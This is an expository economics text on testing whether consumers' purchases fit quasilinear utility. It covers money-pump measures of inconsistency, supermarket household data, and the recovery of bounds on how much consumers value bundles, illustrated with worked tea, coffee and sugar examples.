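When goods are indivisible, a consumer's choices can be optimal and still violate GARP. In an example adapted from Dziewulski and colleagues, someone has 3 shillings and wants as many pieces of fruit as possible. An apple costs 3 shillings and an orange 2, and they buy the apple. The next day the prices swap, and they buy the orange. Both choices are optimal because they can afford only one piece each day, but the choices violate GARP because the other fruit was cheaper each day. This can happen only if the shilling they could have saved is worthless to them. Matthew Polisson and John Quah showed in 2013 that GARP holds again if the consumer can spend the savings on some divisible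 good that they want. Quasilinear utility already includes such a good, which is money.

If we know what someone would buy at every price, a simpler test is enough. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *A Characterization of Combinatorial Demand*, consider a buyer who chooses a package from a finite set of items, with at most one of each. They prove that the buyer's choices come from quasilinear utility if and only if they satisfy two conditions:

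1. Any two choices obey the law of demand.
2. A small enough price change never makes a package optimal that wasn't already among the best.

The second condition is a form of continuity. Suppose someone buys an umbrella at any price up to and including 10 shillings, but never at a higher price. If the umbrella is worth exactly 10 shillings to them, they should be equally happy not to buy it at that price. A complete list of their best choices at 10 shillings must therefore include buying nothing. The law of demand alone would allow the list to contain only the umbrella.

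The proof uses the theorem of Saks and Yu that we met earlier, so the result needs choices at every price and gives us no shortcut for ordinary records. Consider a diner who always orders the middle-priced of three wines:

| Visit | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | C |

The sum around the cycle is zero for every pair of visits, so the diner obeys the law of demand. But the sum around all three visits is (1 − 2) + (1 − 2) + (1 − 2) = −3. The diner paid a shilling extra to have A instead of B, then B instead of C, then C instead of A.

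If we could see what the diner would order at other prices, two orders would reveal the problem. If A had cost 0.5 instead of 2 on the first visit, B would have been the middle-priced wine, and the diner would have ordered B instead of A because A was cheaper.

Chambers and Echenique also find that concavity adds nothing testable here. This claim is weaker than it may sound, because with at most one of each item, no package is a mixture of other packages, so concavity restricts nothing. For example, a left shoe and a right shoe may be worth nothing separately and 10 shillings together, and a concave function can still give these values if it equals 10 shillings times the smaller of the two quantities.

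When people choose from a list of options with several characteristics, however, one option can lie between two others, so assuming concavity can rule out some patterns of choice. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, studies such choices, for example between plans to restore streams and forests. Banzhaf notes that concavity is an additional restriction in that setting and explicitly assumes it.

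### Why income cancels in discrete-choice models

Economists use discrete-choice models to study how people pick one option from a list, such as a way of getting to work. In the standard model, someone with income I who chooses option j at price p_j gets utility

u_j + λ(I − p_j) + ε_j,

where u_j is the part of the option's value that the researcher models and ε_j is a random term for everything else. The term λI is the same for every option, so it can't affect which one is best. The person chooses j over k if

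(u_j + ε_j) − (u_k + ε_k) ≥ λ(p_j − p_k).

Banzhaf shows that we can subtract λI from the utility of every option and divide by λ, which leaves the option's value in money minus its price. This is quasilinear utility again. λ can differ from person to person, so rich and poor people may choose differently, but a pay rise never changes what a given person chooses. The model therefore can't describe a traveller who takes the bus home when she has 20 pounds to spare but takes a taxi when she has 5,020.

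Bhattacharya (2018), in *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice*, cites Domencich and McFadden's 1975 work on urban travel and a 1981 article by Small and Rosen as examples of welfare analysis that relies on this assumption. Its attraction is that it makes benefits easy to calculate. If the random terms follow the distribution used in the popular logit model, the average surplus is

S(p) = (1/λ) ln Σ exp(u_j − λp_j) + a constant,

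where the sum is over all the options. Economists call this the log-sum formula. Just as the slope of the surplus function was minus demand, the slope of this one in p_j is minus the probability that someone chooses option j.

The formula depends heavily on the random terms. Suppose commuters can get to work only by one bus, and the company adds a second bus that is identical in every way the researcher can observe. The sum doubles, so the average surplus rises by ln 2/λ, or about 0.69 shillings if λ is 1. The model gives each bus its own random term, so some commuters prefer the second one for no visible reason. Banzhaf objects that any new option has value in such a model, even one that is worse than an existing option in every observed respect.

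Banzhaf instead looks for the smallest random terms that can explain the choices. In a survey about restoring ecosystems in the southern Appalachians, they averaged about $0.75 in size, compared with about $75 in a conventional model. (This analysis uses a more flexible utility function than the one above, so it isn't a test of quasilinear utility.)

Bhattacharya's method allows any pattern of income effects. When several prices change at once, the area under the demand curves depends on the order we take them in, as it did for tea and coffee when cross-price effects weren't symmetric. But the compensating and equivalent variations are still well defined, and Bhattacharya shows how to calculate their distribution across people from the probabilities of each choice.

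Bhattacharya applied this to data on how people choose between types of fishing trip, such as fishing from a boat or from the shore. The estimated effects of price changes on welfare varied much less with income than the log-sum estimates did, and in the opposite direction. A researcher using the log-sum formula would therefore have been wrong about whether a change favoured richer or poorer anglers. We can't attribute the difference entirely to the missing income effects, because Bhattacharya's method also drops the logit model's assumption about the random terms.

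## How is a failure measured, and how large is it in shopping data?

Long records of real purchases almost always fail the quasilinear test, because a single cycle that violates the test's condition is enough to fail and a record of just 26 purchases has more than 10^25 cycles. Later purchases cannot undo the failure.

A failure may be trivial. Take the shopper whose three purchases of tea and coffee failed together. If tea had cost 1.33 shillings at the third purchase instead of 1, the record would still have failed, but the sum around the cycle would have been only −0.01. At 1.34 shillings, it would have passed. We therefore need to measure how badly a record fails, and money is a natural unit because everything in the model is valued in money.

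### Three measures

The total money pump (TMP) is the most a trader could gain by supplying the consumer's own bundles in a cheaper order. If the trader buys bundle x^σ(t) at prices p^t, where σ is a reordering of the purchases, then

TMP = the largest value of Σ p^t·(x^t − x^σ(t)) over all reorderings σ.

Keeping the original order gains nothing, so TMP is never negative. It is zero exactly when the record passes the test. The shopper's three bundles can come in six orders:

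| Bundles bought at p^1, p^2, p^3 | Total cost |
|---|---|
| x^1, x^2, x^3 (the shopper's order) | 20 |
| x^2, x^3, x^1 | 19 |
| x^2, x^1, x^3 | 21 |
| x^3, x^2, x^1 | 21 |
| x^1, x^3, x^2 | 22 |
| x^3, x^1, x^2 | 25 |

The cheapest order costs 19 shillings, so TMP is 1 shilling, or 5% of what the shopper spent.

The second measure is wasted utility. Suppose the shopper does have a quasilinear utility function but sometimes chooses badly. The best they could do at prices p^t is S(p^t), and what they actually gain is u(x^t) − p^t·x^t. The total waste is

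Σ [S(p^t) − (u(x^t) − p^t·x^t)].

We don't know u, so we give the shopper the benefit of the doubt and use whichever u makes the total waste smallest. We call this smallest waste Q. Suppose the three bundles are worth 8, 10 and 3 shillings. The second purchase was a mistake, because the shopper paid 11 shillings for a bundle worth 10 when they could have bought nothing. We can choose the values of other bundles so that the first and third purchases were the best available, which makes the total waste 1 shilling.

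The third measure, A, is overspending by a consumer who has one budget for all dates and cares about total utility, u(x^1) + u(x^2) + … . It is the most this consumer could have saved while getting the same total utility, again using the u that makes this amount smallest. The trader's order contains the same three bundles as the shopper's, so it gives the same total utility whatever u is. The trader's order costs 1 shilling less, so A is at least 1.

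### Calculating the waste

We can't search through every possible utility function, but we don't have to. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Assessing Misspecification and Aggregation for Structured Preferences*, show that a linear programme is enough, meaning a problem in which we minimise a sum subject to linear inequalities. Choose a value u^t and an error ε^t ≥ 0 for each purchase to

minimise ε^1 + ε^2 + … + ε^T
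subject to u^s ≤ u^t + p^t·(x^s − x^t) + ε^t for all s and t,

where T is the number of purchases. Without the errors, these are the inequalities we used to construct a utility function. Each ε^t is the amount by which purchase t may fall short of the best choice, and the smallest possible sum is Q.

Twenty-six purchases give 650 inequalities, which a computer can handle almost instantly. Adding more goods doesn't add inequalities, because goods enter only through the cost of each bundle.

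The programme gives the size of the waste but may not identify which purchase was the mistake. If the shopper's bundles are worth 9, 11 and 3 shillings instead of 8, 10 and 3, the total waste is still 1 shilling, but the second purchase was fine and the third was wrong, because the shopper could have bought x^1 for 8 shillings.

### Why the three measures are equal

Lanier and colleagues prove that TMP, Q and A are the same number for every record. The proof has three steps.

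First, waste is at least as large as overspending. By the definition of S, any bundle y^t satisfies p^t·y^t ≥ u(y^t) − S(p^t). If a plan y^1, y^2, … gives at least as much total utility as the actual purchases, then adding up over all dates gives

Σ p^t·y^t ≥ Σ u(x^t) − Σ S(p^t).

So no such plan can cost less than the right side. The consumer spent Σ p^t·x^t, and the waste equals this amount minus the right side.

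Second, overspending is at least TMP. The trader's order always gives the same total utility and costs TMP less.

Third, some u has a waste of exactly TMP. Take the trader's cheapest order and pretend that a consumer bought the bundles that way. No further reordering could save money, so this imaginary record satisfies cyclical monotonicity, and some quasilinear utility function rationalises it. With this u, the trader's bundles are the best choices, so

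S(p^t) = u(x^σ(t)) − p^t·x^σ(t).

Over all dates, the u terms add up to the same total as for the real purchases, because the bundles are the same. The waste is therefore the difference in cost between the two orders, which is TMP. Since Q ≥ A ≥ TMP and Q ≤ TMP, all three are equal.

So the trader's profit, the least utility the shopper could have wasted, and the least the shopper could have overspent are all 1 shilling. If we double u, the overspending stays the same because the same plans still reach the original total, but the waste generally changes because u is in shillings and we have changed what the goods are worth.

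### What the number leaves out

The true waste may be larger than TMP. Someone who pays 6 shillings for a bundle worth 2 to them wastes 4 shillings, but if this is their only recorded purchase, TMP is zero.

The true waste may also be smaller if the model is wrong about the consumer's circumstances. The sugar buyer who couldn't borrow before payday bought 2 pounds at 0.5 shillings a pound, then 2.25 pounds at 2/3 of a shilling a pound. Swapping the two quantities would have saved about 0.04 shillings, which is the TMP. But the buyer wasted nothing, since they couldn't have afforded 2.25 pounds before payday.

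Dividing TMP by total spending can also mislead. Suppose the shopper also bought the same amount of bread each time, for 10 shillings. Every order in the table would cost 30 shillings more, so TMP would still be 1 shilling, but that would be 2% of spending instead of 5%, even though the shopper chose tea and coffee no better than before.

We could instead compare TMP with how much the shopper could have saved by responding to prices. The six orders cost 21.33 shillings on average, which is what the shopper would expect to pay if they ignored prices. The cheapest order costs 19, so the shopper could have saved 2.33 shillings and actually saved 1.33. Adding bread doesn't change this comparison. Lanier and colleagues use the long-run version of this potential saving in models of consumers who react to outdated prices. These consumers lose more of the saving when the prices are more outdated.

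### The money pump index

Measuring inconsistency by a trader's profit is older than TMP. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed an index based only on cycles that violate GARP. For each such cycle, they divide the trader's gain by what the consumer spent on the purchases in the cycle, and then take the mean or median over cycles.

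The two measures agree in simple cases. The shopper in the earlier example, who violated GARP with two purchases of tea and coffee, spent 9 shillings each time and could have bought the same two bundles in the other order for 6 shillings each. Both measures give 6 out of 18 shillings, or one third.

For the shopper with three purchases, the index finds nothing, because that record satisfies GARP, although TMP is 1 shilling.

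The measures also differ in how they treat long records. The index is an average, so one large violation among many small ones may hardly affect it, whereas TMP includes every gain the trader can make without using the same purchase twice. A related measure by Smeulders and colleagues (2013) uses only the worst single cycle. As Lanier and colleagues note, TMP is at least as large as the amount of money on which either measure is based, because their trader can exploit more kinds of behaviour over the whole record.

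### How much the trader needs to know

To calculate TMP, we assume that the trader knows every future price and purchase. Lanier and colleagues show that in the long run this assumption doesn't exaggerate how much a trader could really extract.

Suppose sugar costs 1 or 2 shillings a pound, each half the time, and a consumer buys one pound or three, each half the time, without looking at the price. The consumer spends 3 shillings per period on average. A trader who knows only these frequencies can buy three pounds when sugar is cheap and one pound when it is expensive. The trader buys two pounds per period on average, the same as the consumer, so the trader's stock balances in the long run. The trader spends (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 shillings per period on average and gains half a shilling per period.

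The trader needs to know how often each price occurs and how often the consumer buys each bundle, but not which bundles go with which prices. They never have to predict whether the consumer will buy one pound or three. By the theorem, TMP divided by the number of periods approaches this trader's average gain if the pattern of prices and purchases is stable over time and distant periods are nearly independent.

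Short records tend to understate the long-run figure. If we watch the sugar buyer for two periods, we see a violation only if they buy three pounds at the high price and one at the low price. This happens one time in eight and lets the trader gain 2 shillings, so the average gain is 0.125 shillings per period, compared with 0.5 in the long run. In a longer record, the trader can match purchases made further apart. We should be careful when comparing two consumers if one record is much longer than the other.

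### Supermarket purchases

The main study of quasilinear utility in shopping data is Allen and Rehbeck's *Satisficing, Aggregation, and Quasilinear Utility* (2020), which treats each household as a satisficer, someone who settles for a choice that is good enough. The final version appeared in Quantitative Economics in 2026, and the journal checked whether the data and code reproduced its results. The numbers below come from the June 2019 version.

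The data cover food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores between June 1991 and June 1993. Allen and Rehbeck used Echenique, Lee and Shum's version, which combines the purchases by brand and four-week period into 375 goods and 26 periods.

No household passed the quasilinear test. Allen and Rehbeck measured each household's failure with a single number, ε*. This is the smallest error for which some quasilinear utility function puts all 26 of the household's choices within ε* of the maximum utility.

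| | Dollars per four-week period |
|---|---|
| Smallest household ε* | 5.73 |
| Median | 28.59 |
| Mean | 31.96 |
| Largest | 156.42 |
| Average spending | 213.75 |

The mean error is about 15% of spending, but even if the model is right, the average household may have wasted much less than 15% of its food budget. ε* is the trader's average gain per purchase in the worst cycle only, and the household may have made its other purchases perfectly. A cycle has between 2 and 26 purchases, so the average TMP must be between 2 × $31.96, or about $64, and 26 × $31.96, or about $831. That is between 1% and 15% of total spending, which was about $5,560 per household.

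Income effects can't explain most of these failures. Echenique, Lee and Shum had already found that only about 20% of the households satisfied GARP. For the other 80%, no unchanging utility function that increases in every good fits their purchases. At most a fifth of the households behaved as if they had stable preferences but a changing value of money.

Some of the failures may come from treating purchases as consumption, as Allen and Rehbeck do. Suppose a household stocks up on coffee during a sale. In the next period coffee costs $4.50, but the household still has plenty and buys none. Then the price rises to $5, the coffee runs out and the household buys a packet. It bought more at the higher price, which violates the law of demand, even though stocking up was sensible.

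### Groups fit better than households

When Allen and Rehbeck averaged the purchases of all 494 households, the averages passed the quasilinear test exactly. To see how this depends on group size, they drew households at random, averaged their purchases and ran the test again, repeating this 1,000 times for each size.

| Households in group | Pass GARP | Pass quasilinear test | Average ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
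| 1 | about 20% | 0% | about $32 |
| 10 | 70% | 0% | about $7 |
| 50 | 98% | not stated | about $2 |
| 494 | 100% | 63% | $0.20 |

The quasilinear pass rate rose fastest between about 25 and 125 households. The last row is below 100% because the same household could be drawn more than once, so a simulated group of 494 usually leaves out over a third of the real households. These failures suggest that the exact pass was partly luck. Another group of the same size might well have failed, though probably not by much, since the average ε* was about 50 cents among the simulated groups of 494 that failed.

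To see why groups should do better, suppose first that every member is exactly quasilinear and faces the same prices. Let U(X) be the most total utility the members could get by dividing a combined bundle X among themselves. Each member maximises u_i(x_i) − p·x_i separately, so together they maximise U(X) − p·X. The group therefore buys what an imaginary quasilinear consumer with utility U would buy. Economists call this consumer a representative agent.

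For example, suppose one buyer values x pounds of sugar at 2√x shillings and another values x pounds at 4√x shillings. At a price of p shillings per pound, they buy 1/p² and 4/p² pounds, or 5/p² in total. A single consumer who valued X pounds at 2√5·√X shillings would buy the same total and have a surplus of 5/p, which is the sum of the two buyers' surpluses, 1/p and 4/p.

This argument doesn't involve income. If we move 100 shillings from one buyer to the other, neither changes their purchases as long as they still have enough money, so the total stays the same. With income effects, the total could change. If one person spends extra income on tea and another spends it on coffee, moving money from the first to the second makes the group buy less tea and more coffee at the same prices.

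The result extends to consumers who make mistakes. Because the sums around a cycle add up across people and can cancel, the group's ε* is never more than the average of its members' errors, and it is often much less. In an example from Allen and Rehbeck, the price of a good rises from 1 to 2. One person goes from two units to six, and another from six to two. The first has an error of 2 per purchase and the second has none. On average they buy four units at both prices, which passes the test.

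Averaging across people cancels their errors only if they don't all make the same ones. If everyone bought more when prices rose, the average would show the same error. Russell and Thaler suggested in 1985 that individual errors are systematic and don't average out, and Allen and Rehbeck count their own result as evidence against this.

The households may have failed the test because their tastes changed, rather than because they made mistakes. Someone who has guests one month and diets the next can fail while choosing perfectly each time. Allen and Rehbeck prove that if the overall mix of tastes in a large population stays the same, the population's average purchases still come from one quasilinear utility function. Shared changes in taste, such as a craving for turkey in December, would not average out. We can't tell from their data whether mistakes or changing tastes caused the failures,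 which matters for welfare because only mistakes are a loss to the household.

Groups don't always have a representative agent. Allen and Rehbeck contrast their findings with those of Cherchye and colleagues (2016), who used a Spanish survey that divided household spending into 15 broad categories. Each household's spending was consistent with utility maximisation, but the households did not share the response to income that a representative agent requires. Allen and Rehbeck suggest that the difference in the types of goods may explain the contrast. This is plausible, since a richer household is more likely to spend more on travel or housing than to change its brand of cereal.

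### Could random shoppers have passed?

A pass is impressive only if people who didn't fit the model would probably have failed. For the quasilinear test, we can calculate how often random purchases would pass. Suppose each period's bundle is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, whatever the prices are. Then all T! orders of the bundles are equally likely. Ignoring ties, exactly one of them is the cheapest, and the record passes only if the consumer happened to buy in that order. So the probability is

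1/T!.

This is one in six for three purchases, one in 3,628,800 for ten, and about one in 4 × 10^26 for 26, regardless of the number of goods.

GARP has no such general formula, so researchers usually estimate its pass rate by simulation. It can be much easier to pass than the quasilinear test, as the six orders of the shopper's bundles show. At all three sets of prices, x^2 costs the most, x^1 costs less and x^3 costs the least. Each link in a chain of revealed preferences therefore goes from a more expensive bundle to a cheaper one, so no chain can lead back to its start. All six orders satisfy GARP, but only the one that costs 19 shillings passes the quasilinear test. In general, GARP has little power when some bundles are much larger than others, so it is more surprising that the supermarket averages passed the quasilinear test than that they passed GARP.

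If each household's purchases are random draws, so are the averages, and the probability of an exact pass is still 1/T! for a group of any size. The formula needs adjusting when goods come in whole packets. Averaging the purchases of households that ignored prices therefore can't explain why the 494 households passed.

But averaging shrinks the failure even for random shoppers. A larger group's average purchases vary less from period to period, so a trader has less to gain. For purely random purchases, ε* should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, from $32 to about $6.40 with 25 households and $1.44 with 494. In the simulations, ε* for real households fell further, to about $3 and $0.20, but much of that decline would have happened with random purchases too.

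The same problem affects a statistical test that Allen and Rehbeck report. Treating the 494 households as a sample from a larger population, they estimate with 95% confidence that the population's ε* is between zero and $3.17. The upper bound is below the smallest household error, $5.73. But a population that ignored prices would buy the same average bundle in every period, so its ε* would be zero. The exact pass by the actual households is stronger evidence that people responded to prices as the model predicts.

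Even the exact pass doesn't show that income effects are absent. It rules out shoppers who ignore prices, but shoppers who respond strongly to prices and slightly to income could also pass. Brand prices can change a lot from month to month because of sales, while the average income of several hundred households probably changes little in two years. Allen and Rehbeck acknowledge that the model might fit less well over a longer period, when income effects have more time to appear.

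## What can be recovered about the consumer's values?

When a record passes the test, the shortest-route method gives a quasilinear utility function that fits it. If we know only that the sugar buyer, who values x pounds at 2√x shillings, bought one pound at 1 shilling a pound and four pounds at 0.5, we can start from the first purchase and set u(1) = 0. The arrow to the second purchase has length 1 × (4 − 1) = 3, so u(4) = 3. For other quantities, u(x) is again the smallest of u(x^t) + p^t·(x − x^t) over all purchases t, which here is the smaller of x − 1 and 0.5x + 1.

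This function fits both purchases, but it isn't the buyer's own. It assigns the three extra pounds a value of 3 shillings, but they are worth 2 to the buyer. Starting from the second purchase instead gives another function that fits, which assigns the same three pounds a value of 1.5 shillings. Any weighted average of these two functions also fits, so the purchases are consistent with every value from 1.5 to 3 shillings.

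### Bounds from a few purchases

We can derive these limits without constructing u. At 1 shilling a pound, the buyer could have bought three more pounds for 3 shillings but didn't, so they are worth at most 3 shillings to the buyer. At 0.5 shillings a pound, the buyer paid 1.5 shillings for those three pounds, so they are worth at least 1.5 shillings.

A purchase in between narrows the range. Suppose the buyer also bought 2.25 pounds at 2/3 of a shilling a pound:

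| Change in pounds | Worth at least | Worth at most | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.25 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2.25 to 4 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 1.71 | 2.42 | 2 |

The buyer spends 1 shilling more on four pounds than on one, so the fall in price from 1 to 0.5 shillings a pound makes them between 0.71 and 1.42 shillings better off, and the true gain is 1 shilling.

The uncertainty in each step is the extra quantity times the fall in price. If we observed purchases at evenly spaced quantities from one pound to four, n steps would leave a range of 1.5/n shillings, so thirty steps would give the value to within 0.05 shillings.

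With several goods, indirect comparisons can also tighten the bounds. Sákovics points out that the length of the shortest route from purchase t to purchase s is an upper limit on u(x^s) − u(x^t). The shortest route back gives the lower limit. In the record of tea and coffee that passed the test after we raised the third price of tea to 2 shillings, direct comparisons show that x^1 is worth between 4 and 8 shillings more than x^3. The route through purchase 2 raises the lower limit to 6. Similarly, x^2 is worth 1 to 2 shillings more than x^1, and 8 to 10 more than x^3.

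We can't choose these differences independently. Since x^2 is worth at least 8 shillings more than x^3, if it is worth only 1 shilling more than x^1, then x^1 must be worth at least 7 shillings more than x^3.

The closer a record is to failing, the narrower some of its ranges are, so narrow bounds aren't always a good sign. This is because the width of each range is the length of the shortest round trip through the two purchases, and a record fails when some round trip has a negative length. If tea had cost 1⅓ shillings at the third purchase, the record would have only just passed, and all three differences would be known exactly, as 2, 6 and 8 shillings.

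### Bundles the consumer never bought

Assuming that u is concave doesn't change the bounds for bundles in the record, because concave functions can reach both the upper and lower bounds. The assumption does affect the bounds for other bundles, even though purchases at fixed prices can't test it.

We saw that a consumer who buys one pound and later three, both at 1 shilling a pound, values the two extra pounds together at exactly 2 shillings. Lanier and colleagues use a case like this to show what concavity adds. The second pound is worth at most 1 shilling, since the consumer once stopped at one pound. If u is concave, the third can't be worth more than the second, so each is worth exactly 1 shilling. Without concavity, the second pound could be worth almost nothing and the third almost 2 shillings.

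Some values have no upper limit at all. Suppose our only record is one pound of sugar at 1 shilling. The pound is worth at least the shilling that the buyer paid, but it could be worth a thousand. The function

u(x) = the smaller of x − 1 and 1,000(x − 1)

fits the purchase and makes the first pound worth 1,000 shillings. To cap its value, we would need to see the buyer go without. If we had once seen Marshall's tea drinker buy nothing at 21 shillings, for example, we would know that his first pound was worth at most 21.

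There is no such problem with larger quantities. The sugar buyer stopped at four pounds when the price was 0.5, so five more pounds are worth at most 2.5 shillings to them. If more sugar is never a bad thing, they are worth at least zero. (The true value is 2.)

With several goods and a concave u, we can put a lower limit on a bundle's value only if it contains at least as much of every good as some purchased bundle or mixture of purchased bundles. The tea and coffee shopper always bought at least one pound of each, so we can't say how much worse off they would be with four pounds of tea and no coffee. We can often put a value on a change in the price of coffee, but not on the disappearance of coffee from the shops.

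### Sums of money instead of rankings

Ordinary revealed preference recovers much less. Lanier and colleagues compare their bounds with a method that Hal Varian published in 1982, which checks whether every well-behaved utility function that fits a record ranks one bundle above another. For the shopper's record, it ranks x^2 above x^1 and x^1 above x^3, but it can't show that the first gap is 1 to 2 shillings and the second 6 to 8. In Afriat's inequalities, an unknown λ^t multiplies each price difference, so the differences in u have no fixed unit.

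Quasilinear utility can also rank bundles that GARP leaves unranked. Suppose a consumer makes these two purchases:

| Prices of tea and coffee | Cost of (5, 1) | Cost of (4, 3) | Cost of (1, 6) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 7 | 7 | (5, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 11 | 11 | 8 | (4, 3) |

GARP doesn't determine whether the consumer prefers (5, 1) to (1, 6), because (1, 6) cost more when the consumer bought (5, 1), and they never bought (1, 6). But the first purchase implies that (4, 3) is worth at most 1 shilling more than (5, 1), and the second implies that (1, 6) is worth at least 3 shillings less than (4, 3). So (1, 6) is worth at least 2 shillings less than (5, 1).

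This conclusion depends on the assumption that a shilling was worth the same to the consumer on both occasions. If λ was much lower at the second purchase, the 3 shillings they gave up then may have been worth less to them than the 1 shilling they saved at the first.

### From a demand function to a utility function

If we know what the consumer would buy at every price, the ranges shrink to nothing. We first add up demand to get the surplus function S(p), apart from a constant. Bedard and Goeree (2025), in *Tropical analysis*, then recover a concave u from

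u(x) = the smallest of S(p) + p·x over all prices p.

This works because S(p) is by definition at least u(x) − p·x, so u(x) is at most S(p) + p·x. The two are equal at prices where the consumer buys x. The formula for a finite record is the same but uses only the observed prices p^t, where S(p^t) = u(x^t) − p^t·x^t.

For the sugar buyer, adding up the demand 1/p² over all prices above p gives S(p) = 1/p. The sum 1/p + px is smallest at p = 1/√x, where each term equals √x. So u(x) = 2√x, the function we started with.

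A smooth demand function must satisfy two conditions for this to work. Cross-price effects must be symmetric, so that we get the same S whatever order we take the prices in. The function must also obey the law of demand, so that S is convex. If someone bought more sugar as its price rose, we could still add up their purchases across prices, but the result would be concave over that range, whereas a surplus function is always convex.

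Bedard and Goeree's argument shows why these two conditions replace the long list of cycles in the finite test. Suppose prices move in a straight line from p^k to p^(k+1). By the law of demand, the consumer buys less and less of whatever is becoming more expensive, so the old bundle overstates the total loss along the way:

x^k·(p^(k+1) − p^k) ≥ the sum of demand along the line.

If we add these inequalities around a closed loop of prices, symmetry makes the right sides sum to zero. The left sides therefore sum to at least zero, which is cyclical monotonicity with the cycle reversed. Bedard and Goeree extend the argument to demand that jumps or has several best bundles at one price, as it does for indivisible goods. Instead of symmetry, they require demand to integrate to zero around every closed loop.

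For a case with two goods, take the consumer who buys 10 − 2p_1 + p_2 pounds of tea and 8 + p_1 − 2p_2 pounds of coffee. Adding up demand gives

S(p) = p_1² + p_2² − p_1p_2 − 10p_1 − 8p_2 + a constant,

and the formula for u then gives

u(x) = a constant − [(10 − x_1)² + (10 − x_1)(8 − x_2) + (8 − x_2)²]/3.

When tea and coffee each cost 1 shilling a pound, the consumer buys nine pounds of tea and seven of coffee. At those quantities, the slope of u in each good is (2 + 1)/3 = 1, which equals its price.

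### Recovery without borrowing or concavity

The classic theory of integrability, which asks when a demand function comes from some utility function, doesn't fit this case well. Dubé, Joo and Kim (2022) explain in *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory* that the theory requires demand to make sense at every combination of prices and income, with the consumer spending exactly what they have. Demand that doesn't depend on income can't meet this requirement. If someone buys four pounds of sugar at 0.5 shillings a pound whatever their income, they spend 2 shillings, which would leave them with negative money if their income were 1 shilling.

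Nocke and Schutz (2015), in *Multiproduct-Firm Oligopoly*, avoid the problem by considering only incomes that cover the purchase. Under their definition, the bundle must be the consumer's single best affordable choice at every such income. This serves the same purpose as borrowing did earlier. Any other bundle is affordable at a high enough income, and the consumer still doesn't buy it, so it can't be better.

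The definition doesn't require u to be concave, and Castillo and Freer cite Nocke and Schutz's 2017 paper for treating the problem without that assumption. But at the bundles the consumer would buy at some price, u must agree with a concave function, because its value there is the minimum of many affine functions. Nocke and Schutz remove the need to know in advance that u is concave everywhere.

They also allow u to be minus infinity for some bundles. One case of the demand systems in their 2015 paper shows why. A consumer always spends 1 shilling in total on tea and coffee, and their surplus function is

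S(p) = ln(1/p_1 + 1/p_2) + a constant.

This demand function comes from the utility function u(x) = 2 ln(√x_1 + √x_2) + a constant. If both prices fall from 1 to 0.5, the consumer gains ln 2, or about 0.69 shillings. But u falls without limit as both quantities approach zero, so no sum of money could compensate this consumer for losing both goods. Even the complete demand function therefore gives no finite total value for the two goods, although it gives the exact value of every price change.

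### What fixed prices never reveal

If u isn't concave, the formula gives the lowest concave function that is nowhere below u, as Bedard and Goeree point out. We can't recover any dips in u below that function.

Suppose a household wants two barrels of water for cooking and two for a bath. The first two barrels are worth 10 shillings to it, the third adds 0.5 and the fourth adds 4.5. At any fixed price below 2.5 shillings per barrel, the household prefers four barrels to two. Above 2.5, it prefers two or fewer, and no fixed price leads it to buy three.

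We can infer from the switch at 2.5 shillings that the third and fourth barrels are together worth 5. Splitting this evenly, as the formula does, gives a value of 12.5 shillings for three barrels, but they are really worth 10.5. Purchases at fixed prices show only that three barrels are worth at most 12.5 shillings, and at least 10 if more water is never worse.

The error doesn't affect predictions about purchases at other fixed prices, or the surplus from them, because the household never wants three barrels. It can matter for other policies. Suppose water costs 2 shillings a barrel and the government limits each household to three:

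| Barrels | True gain | Gain using the recovered u |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 (before the limit) | 7 | 7 |

We would predict that the household buys three barrels and loses 0.5 shillings. It actually buys two and loses 1.

Nonlinear prices can let us infer some values that we can't infer from fixed prices. The household turned down a third barrel at 1 shilling on the earlier price list, so three barrels are worth at most 11 shillings to it.

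### When the record fails

No quasilinear utility function fits a record that fails the test, but some functions imply less waste than others. Lanier and colleagues keep those that minimise total waste and use a linear programme to calculate how much the difference in value between two bundles can vary among them. To compare bundles a and b, we keep the inequalities from the programme that calculated the waste, fix the sum of the errors at TMP, and maximise u^a − u^b. Minimising the same difference gives the lower limit. If the consumer never bought one of the two bundles, the programme must also find prices at which that bundle would have been the best choice. This step assumes that u is concave.

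The shopper's original record of tea and coffee has a TMP of 1 shilling, and the programme gives these limits:

| Difference in value | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| x^2 over x^1 | 2 | 3 |
| x^1 over x^3 | 5 | 6 |
| x^2 over x^3 | 7 | 8 |

The ranges exist because we don't know which purchase was the mistake. Some of the values above make it the second purchase, and others make it the third. If the three bundles are worth 8, 11 and 3 shillings, it was the first. All other values within the limits spread the same shilling of waste over two or three purchases.

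These ranges are no wider than those for the record that passed, even though this shopper made mistakes. They look precise because we assumed that the shopper wasted only 1 shilling, the least possible. If the bundles are really worth 8, 14 and 3 shillings, the shopper wasted 5 shillings and x^2 is worth 6 more than x^1, which is far outside the range. To trust the bounds, we need a reason to think that the true utility function is among those that imply the least waste.

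### When the consumer gets prices wrong

Lanier and colleagues describe one kind of mistake for which this is true. The consumer chooses the best bundle for the prices they have in mind, which aren't the actual prices. The key condition is that perceived prices follow the same distribution as true prices over time, so the consumer can be wrong about which weeks are cheap but not about how often each price occurs.

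Outdated prices are their simplest example. Suppose sugar costs 1 or 0.5 shillings a pound, with equal chances each week, and the buyer responds to last week's price. They buy one pound in half the weeks and four in the other half, as they would if they knew the current price, but often in the wrong weeks. The trader's cheapest order moves the four-pound purchases to the cheap weeks. In a long record, this reproduces what the buyer would have done with correct prices, so the true u fits the reordered purchases. Lanier and colleagues prove that the functions with the least waste are exactly those that fit the trader's cheapest order, so the true u is one of them.

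With only two prices, we still learn just that the three extra pounds are worth between 1.5 and 3 shillings. If the price can take any value between 0.5 and 1, the recovered function approaches the true one, up to a constant, as the record grows. This holds for the quantities the buyer buys, from one pound to four. The theorem makes the same assumptions about long records as the theorem about the trader's average gain.

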